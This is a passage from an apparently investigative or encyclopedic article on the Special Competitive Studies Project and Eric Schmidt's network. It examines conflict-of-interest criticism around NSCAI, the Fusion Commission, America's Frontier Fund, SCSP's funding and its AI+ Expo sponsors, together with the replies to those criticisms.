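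The commission justified spending so much mainly by pointing to China. Nuclear News' *Bipartisan commission report urges national fusion strategy* (2025) cites the commission's figures, which show that China had invested at least $6.5 billion since 2023, almost three times what the Energy Department's fusion program received over the same period. That implies the program had received a little over $2 billion, and the commission was asking for more than four times as much.

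Among the members' firms, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion have the most to gain. Both are trying to build commercial fusion machines, and SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Announces Four Commissioners Joining Fusion Commission* describes them that way, so their interest was public. They would be natural candidates for the work created by a program of demonstration plants. DCVC could benefit if it holds shares in fusion companies, and the two laboratories could benefit from any increase in federal research. Marvell and PJM have a weaker connection, through the electricity that data centers use.

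The heads of two fusion companies sat on a panel that asked for public money for fusion. There is no public record of who proposed the $10 billion, or of whether Mumgaard or Kirtley withdrew from any part of the discussion. Commonwealth also spoke to Congress directly. Three weeks before the report appeared, Mumgaard (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Bob Mumgaard*, told a House subcommittee about the industry's surge in private investment. He had also testified to the same committee in 2021.

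The senators matter at least as much as the companies. Cantwell's CHIPS and Science Act had authorized nearly $7 billion for fusion research and pilot projects, although Congress has to approve the spending separately. In SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Announces Co-Chairs* (2024), she called her state "the world's leading hub for fusion energy". Helion is based there. Two of the people who would vote on the request had led the panel that made it, and a company from Cantwell's state had taken part. This is ordinary behavior for a senator, but it gives a private commission an advantage that most think tanks' reports don't have.

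Another member, Dabbar, became deputy secretary of commerce in 2025, while the commission was still at work. The Energy Department runs the main fusion program, so he had less say over it in his new post than he would have had in his old one. Menezes, who had sat on the commission, praised its final report as "a critical guide" to winning the fusion race. His statement came from USEA, the energy association he leads. Schmidt signed a letter in the report, in which SCSP (2025) promised clean and abundant power given "continued commitment and investment".

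### AI governance: rules at home, speed in the military

SCSP's work on AI regulation suggests that it doesn't simply speak for the technology industry. In June 2023 it issued a memo on the options for an authority to govern AI. In November it published a framework for identifying the "highly consequential" AI uses that deserve the closest attention, written with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. Both documents assume that the government should have some role in overseeing AI.

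The work falls within Rama Elluru's job at SCSP, and she has no known stake in an AI company. Her time as a patent judge may explain an interest in how an authority reaches its decisions, but that is a guess. Her title doesn't show how much of either document she wrote.

Support for regulation doesn't rule out industry influence either. A month before the memo, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a new agency to license powerful AI models. Large companies can often comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business. A framework that concentrates on the most consequential uses would also leave most products alone, which could appeal to companies as well as to a regulator with a small staff.

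SCSP's leaders have mostly pressed for speed on military AI. In their letter in *Offset-X Evolved*, Schmidt and Bajraktari write that "the fastest learner, iterator, and adaptor wins", and that commanders need AI to decide faster than their opponents. They expect fighting to move from "a war with machines to a war of machines".

That raises the question of how much control people would keep. Work told Eliason in 2017 that the country had to debate keeping humans in decisions about lethal force. In his October 2025 interview with Manea, Bajraktari described a shift from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop". A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. This doesn't contradict SCSP's position in its 2022 defense report that American forces should continue to follow the laws of war even if their enemies did not, but the shift does leave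 less time for anyone to notice a mistake. *Offset-X Evolved* lists Ylber Bajraktari and members and fellows of the defense team as its eight authors. Elluru is not among them.

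## The conflict-of-interest criticism and the replies

The critics' argument has four parts:

- The people who advise on technology policy also hold interests that the policy affects.
- Their access to officials gives their advice unusual weight.
- The advice favors their interests.
- The public can't see enough to judge.

Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others, and most of the evidence concerns Schmidt or the federal commission rather than SCSP's own staff and advisers.

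### Interests

In October 2022, CNBC published the most detailed account of Schmidt's interests, *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022). Javers counted over 50 AI investments made by Schmidt, or by funds and other bodies linked to him, while he chaired NSCAI. Five months after his appointment, for example, Schmidt invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to help companies manage freight.

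Schmidt made only a handful of these investments directly. Venture capital firms that he and his family foundation had partly financed made dozens of the others, and outside investors in such firms don't usually choose the companies. He still stood to gain if the AI industry as a whole did well, and NSCAI advised on the whole industry.

Some of his holdings were closer to the commission's work than Beacon was. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military and has had government contracts. It also lists SandboxAQ, a spin-off from Google's parent company that works on AI and quantum technology.

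Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were "absolutely a conflict of interest", though legal. Javers found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing, and his spokesperson said he had followed every procedure. Congress had designed the commission to include people from the industry, among them executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft.

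None of this shows that the staff had similar interests. More than a dozen of them followed Schmidt to SCSP, by CNBC's count, and their pay is the main financial tie in the records. Besides paying Gable and Ponmakha, Schmidt's foundation paid Tara Rigler $342,525 and Joe Wang $298,650 in 2023, according to ProPublica. A salary gives staff a reason not to contradict the person who funds it, as at any think tank with a single donor, but it isn't a stake in an AI company. Among the senior advisers, Flournoy's consulting work and Work's seat on Raytheon's board are closer to what critics have in mind.

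### Access

NSCAI gave Congress finished legal text as well as recommendations, and Congress passed some of that text word for word, according to Javers. The fiscal 2023 defense bill also included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. At an event in September 2021, Schmidt credited his staff with the idea of writing "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". He said their work had "modified" one bill by $200 billion, and that a separate team had similarly affected classified legislation.

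A chairman praising his staff at their own event may well exaggerate, and CNBC's story has no independent support for the $200 billion. The matching text is better evidence, because anyone can compare the two documents. A person close to Schmidt replied, about the classified proposals, that members of Congress and their staff decided what to use. That is true of all draft legislation that outsiders supply, and the outsiders still have the advantage of having written the draft.

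SCSP took on the people who had done this work, but it did not take over NSCAI's mandate to advise Congress. No one in Congress is obliged to read SCSP's advice, so SCSP's influence depends more on personal contacts and on arrangements such as the Fusion Commission, which had two senators as co-chairs.

Schmidt has had other ways of reaching officials. Winters cites a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. As far as Winters's account shows, SCSP played no part in that arrangement, but the arrangement makes it harder to tell how much of the network's access comes from SCSP.

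### America's Frontier Fund

The clearest case of SCSP advisers supporting a policy that could benefit an organization they help run involves America's Frontier Fund (AFF), a nonprofit investment fund. The main source on this case is *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published in July 2023.

Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated the fund on September 1, 2021, a month before NSCAI closed. Its president was Gilman Louie, the NSCAI commissioner and onetime SCSP adviser, who had earlier run In-Q-Tel. Flournoy and H.R. McMaster sat on its board. A press release that the fund later removed listed Schmidt among "AFF's Board of Directors and anchor funders", so it is unclear whether he was a director or a funder. The foundation that owns SCSP, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, helped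 pay for AFF. Its *Form 990-PF* (2022) lists a $3 million grant for AFF in 2021, paid through another charity, the New Venture Fund.

The policy was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the US semiconductor industry and authorized another $10 billion for regional technology hubs. The fund's leaders and their allies campaigned for it in several ways:

- In February 2022, Schmidt and Flournoy signed a letter asking congressional leaders to fund semiconductor manufacturing.
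- In March, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Schmidt and McMaster for a panel of national security experts who were pushing for the bill.
- In May, Louie sent a Senate subcommittee the fund's priorities, which included technology hubs away from the coasts.
- Six days later, Jack Shanahan, an SCSP adviser, joined the fund's chief scientist on a panel about why the bill was crucial.

In its registration documents, AFF forecast $100 million in federal contracts by the end of 2023. In November 2022, New Mexico's state investment council approved $100 million for an AFF-managed fund to support start-ups in Albuquerque. The Tech Transparency Project argues that AFF designed the New Mexico plan to fit the new hub program.

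AFF replied that it had "applauded" the act but "did not lobby for its passage", and that it had neither applied for nor received any CHIPS money. But it paid the law firm Arnold & Porter at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022. The denial could still be true if the firm was lobbying about something else, such as how agencies would spend the money. Federal lobbying law also doesn't count testimony to a committee as lobbying. But the fund was trying to hire someone to work on microelectronics legislation around the same time, so AFF seems to be using a narrow definition of "lobby".

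The fund's founders also had a contact in the White House science office, Chris McGuire, who had been NSCAI's research director. Louie met him on August 4, 2021, four weeks before the fund legally existed, and Blashek had already sent him a brief on the plan. A spokesperson said that the founders had spoken to "a number of relevant thought leaders and experts" beforehand. The emails that the Tech Transparency Project describes don't show McGuire doing the fund any favors.

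This is good evidence of a shared campaign, since the same few people were advisers, advocates and fund directors. The evidence of a payoff is much weaker, because the New Mexico money came from a state and the Tech Transparency Project had found no federal CHIPS money going to the fund when it published.

### Open meetings and private ones

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to hold open meetings, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. NSCAI at first refused to comply with either. EPIC asked for access during the commission's first year, got no response and sued. A court then ordered NSCAI to open its meetings and records to the public.

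The records showed some of what outside groups had told the commission. According to Winters, one presentation framed US AI policy as direct competition with China, and another discussed combining psychology with AI in video interviews and in tracking people's behavior. SCSP's staff page credits Ponmakha with ensuring that NSCAI complied with the advisory committee law. The page doesn't mention the lawsuit, though its description may well be accurate for the later period.

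SCSP has no such duties. The advisory committee law covers groups that the federal government sets up or uses for advice, and the Supreme Court has read "uses" narrowly. In 1989 it ruled that the law did not cover an American Bar Association committee, even though the Justice Department regularly asked that committee about possible judges. SCSP can therefore meet privately and withhold its drafts. Winters calls it a "privatized version" of the commission.

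The move to a private body made less difference to what people could learn about Schmidt's finances, because the public rules had never revealed them. His confidential disclosure at NSCAI ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other commissioners', and the government withheld all of it from EPIC. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told CNBC that the federal ethics system was partly to blame, because each agency chooses its own ethics officer and no one is in overall charge. In 2010 the House passed a bill to keep people with conflicts of interest off advisory commissions, but it died in the Senate.

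More information came from a different rule, which requires anyone outside government who testifies to a House committee to complete a disclosure form. The committee must publish the form no later than a day after the hearing. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Schmidt (2023) named Rebellion Defense, SandboxAQ, Civis Analytics and his family office, Hillspire, among the companies where he was a director, officer or adviser. He also stated that SCSP had received no federal grants or contracts related to the hearing in the previous three years. He gave no amounts, mentioned "numerous investments" without naming them, and described his list as incomplete. The form also covers only the witness, not the dozens of people who contribute to an SCSP report.

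### Who pays for SCSP

In 2022 a person close to Schmidt told CNBC that SCSP "openly discloses that it is solely funded by" Schmidt's foundation, and that it had "no relationship to any personal investment activities of Dr. Schmidt". But in 2021 the foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, paid Hillspire $2.35 million for legal, technical, accounting and investment services. The foundation reported that its dealings with insiders fell within the exceptions that tax law allows. The payment links SCSP's funder to Schmidt's investment operation, though it doesn't show that his investments affect SCSP's recommendations.

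SCSP cost $13.4 million to run in one year, apparently 2022, according to Granted AI, a grant-search site that copies data from tax returns.

Companies began to contribute later, through the AI+ Expo, SCSP's annual exhibition in Washington. The 2024 event had 29 sponsors and 156 exhibitors, according to SCSP's *Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm, Booz Allen Hamilton and Domino Data Lab Partner* (2025). Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Booz Allen returned as sponsors in 2025, as did Palantir, which sells data software to the military. In SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025), Bajraktari called Palantir a "long-time partner". The new sponsors that year included the chip designer Arm and the American Security Fund, an AI policy advocacy group.

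With the expo sponsorship, the 2022 statement no longer describes everyone who pays for SCSP's activities. The sponsorship doesn't make the statement false, since the expo did not exist then. Several sponsors sell to the departments that SCSP advises, and Flournoy has served on the board of one of them, Booz Allen.

SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a sales page for the next expo, offers companies the chance to meet "18,000+ key decision makers". Booths cost from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for 900 square feet. If 200 exhibitors each paid $5,500, the starting price of a standard small booth, SCSP would collect $1.1 million. That is small next to a budget of $13.4 million, and the event itself must cost a good deal. But the page does not list sponsorship prices, and sponsorship could bring in much more.

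Trade shows routinely sell access to customers, but this one's organizer also recommends what the government should buy. No evidence has emerged that a sponsor has influenced an SCSP report, though an organization that wants its sponsors to return has some reason not to displease them.

It isn't clear where the sponsorship money goes. SCSP's staff handle sponsorship inquiries, but the expo appears to have no published accounts. The foundation reported $831,522 in "other income" for 2024, according to ProPublica, but sponsorship could just as easily be counted in its $255 million in contributions, or go to a separate organization. The same filings list Bajraktari's pay as $341,718 for 2023, with a note that his post ran only to May, and as zero for 2024, so that year he either worked unpaid or was paid by someone else.

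The SCSP Action Program may be a separate organization. The Org, an online staff directory, lists Jenilee Keefe Singer as senior director of government affairs for both SCSP and the Action Program. No public description of the program's work has been found. Charities often put "action" in the name of a sister organization that can lobby more freely, and Singer's job would fit that, but this is a guess.

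SCSP would have a reason to want one. Private foundations pay a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying, and Schmidt's foundation reported that it had not tried to influence legislation in 2021. But the law lets a foundation publish nonpartisan research on a bill and advise a committee at its written request. SCSP's government affairs staff can therefore do a lot of work with Congress without lobbying in the legal sense.

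### Do the interests explain the advice?

Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, told CNBC that a technology billionaire in charge of a body like NSCAI will always conclude that the government should "give my investments more money". NSCAI's final report is consistent with that claim, since it called for $40 billion in federal spending on AI and close work with companies. But the commissioners could have made the same recommendations simply because they believed that the United States was falling behind.

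One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at what people thought before they had a stake. Work was promoting AI and autonomous weapons at the Pentagon before he joined Raytheon's board. At the White House in 2017, Schadlow was writing about competition with China, and she has few known business ties even now. The test is less useful for Schmidt, because he already had a fortune in technology when he was calling for more federal science funding in 2017, before NSCAI existed.

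Concern about China is also common to both parties, and most of Washington would still share it if SCSP closed. Goldman attended the AI+ Expo and a separate gala in the same week, and reports in *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington* (2025) that winning the AI race against China dominated both. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, told the gala, "We must win the AI race". Three years earlier, President Biden's commerce secretary was recruiting experts to make the security case for the CHIPS Act.

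Still, this agreement has some ties to the industry. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sponsored the gala. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China when Schmidt testified to it for SCSP in 2023, was Palantir's head of defense by 2025. In that role he endorsed the expo and described an "AI arms race" with China. He was a China hawk long before Palantir hired him, so his views didn't come from the job, but they may be why the company wanted him.

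Much the same is true of SCSP's advisers. Schmidt and Bajraktari had good reason to recruit people who already agreed with them, and if they did, the advisers' views need not have been changed by anyone's interests. This is probably the best reply to the claim that money buys the recommendations. But critics can still make a more modest claim that is harder to answer, that money determines whose sincere opinions get a staff, a conference and a hearing in Congress. EPIC, for example, urged NSCAI to recommend binding limits on AI, but according to Winters the commission failed to make specific recommendations to protect individuals.

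Any bias from private interests is more likely to show up in the remedies SCSP chooses than in its view of China, because the same worry about China could justify public laboratories, subsidies for private ones or stricter rules for AI companies. At the expo, Goldman heard a lot about drones and faster military purchasing and nothing about copyright. That week the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, accused AI companies of using subsidies and steady public contracts to reduce their own financial risk.

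SCSP's record on regulation is mixed. In 2022 it published a blog post that, according to Winters, attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". In its 2023 work on AI governance, SCSP accepted a role for government oversight. It may have changed its mind, or its staff may have disagreed with one another.

Although Shaub was critical, he told CNBC that it was "extremely important to have experts in the government". People who have run a Pentagon office or funded a defense start-up know things that a disinterested outsider would take years to learn, and a rule against all financial ties would exclude most of them. Shaub suggested milder steps: Schmidt could tell the public about his AI investments, release his full financial disclosure, or stop investing in AI while chairing the commission. SCSP could easily adopt a version of the first by listing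 the relevant interests of its authors and advisers in each report.
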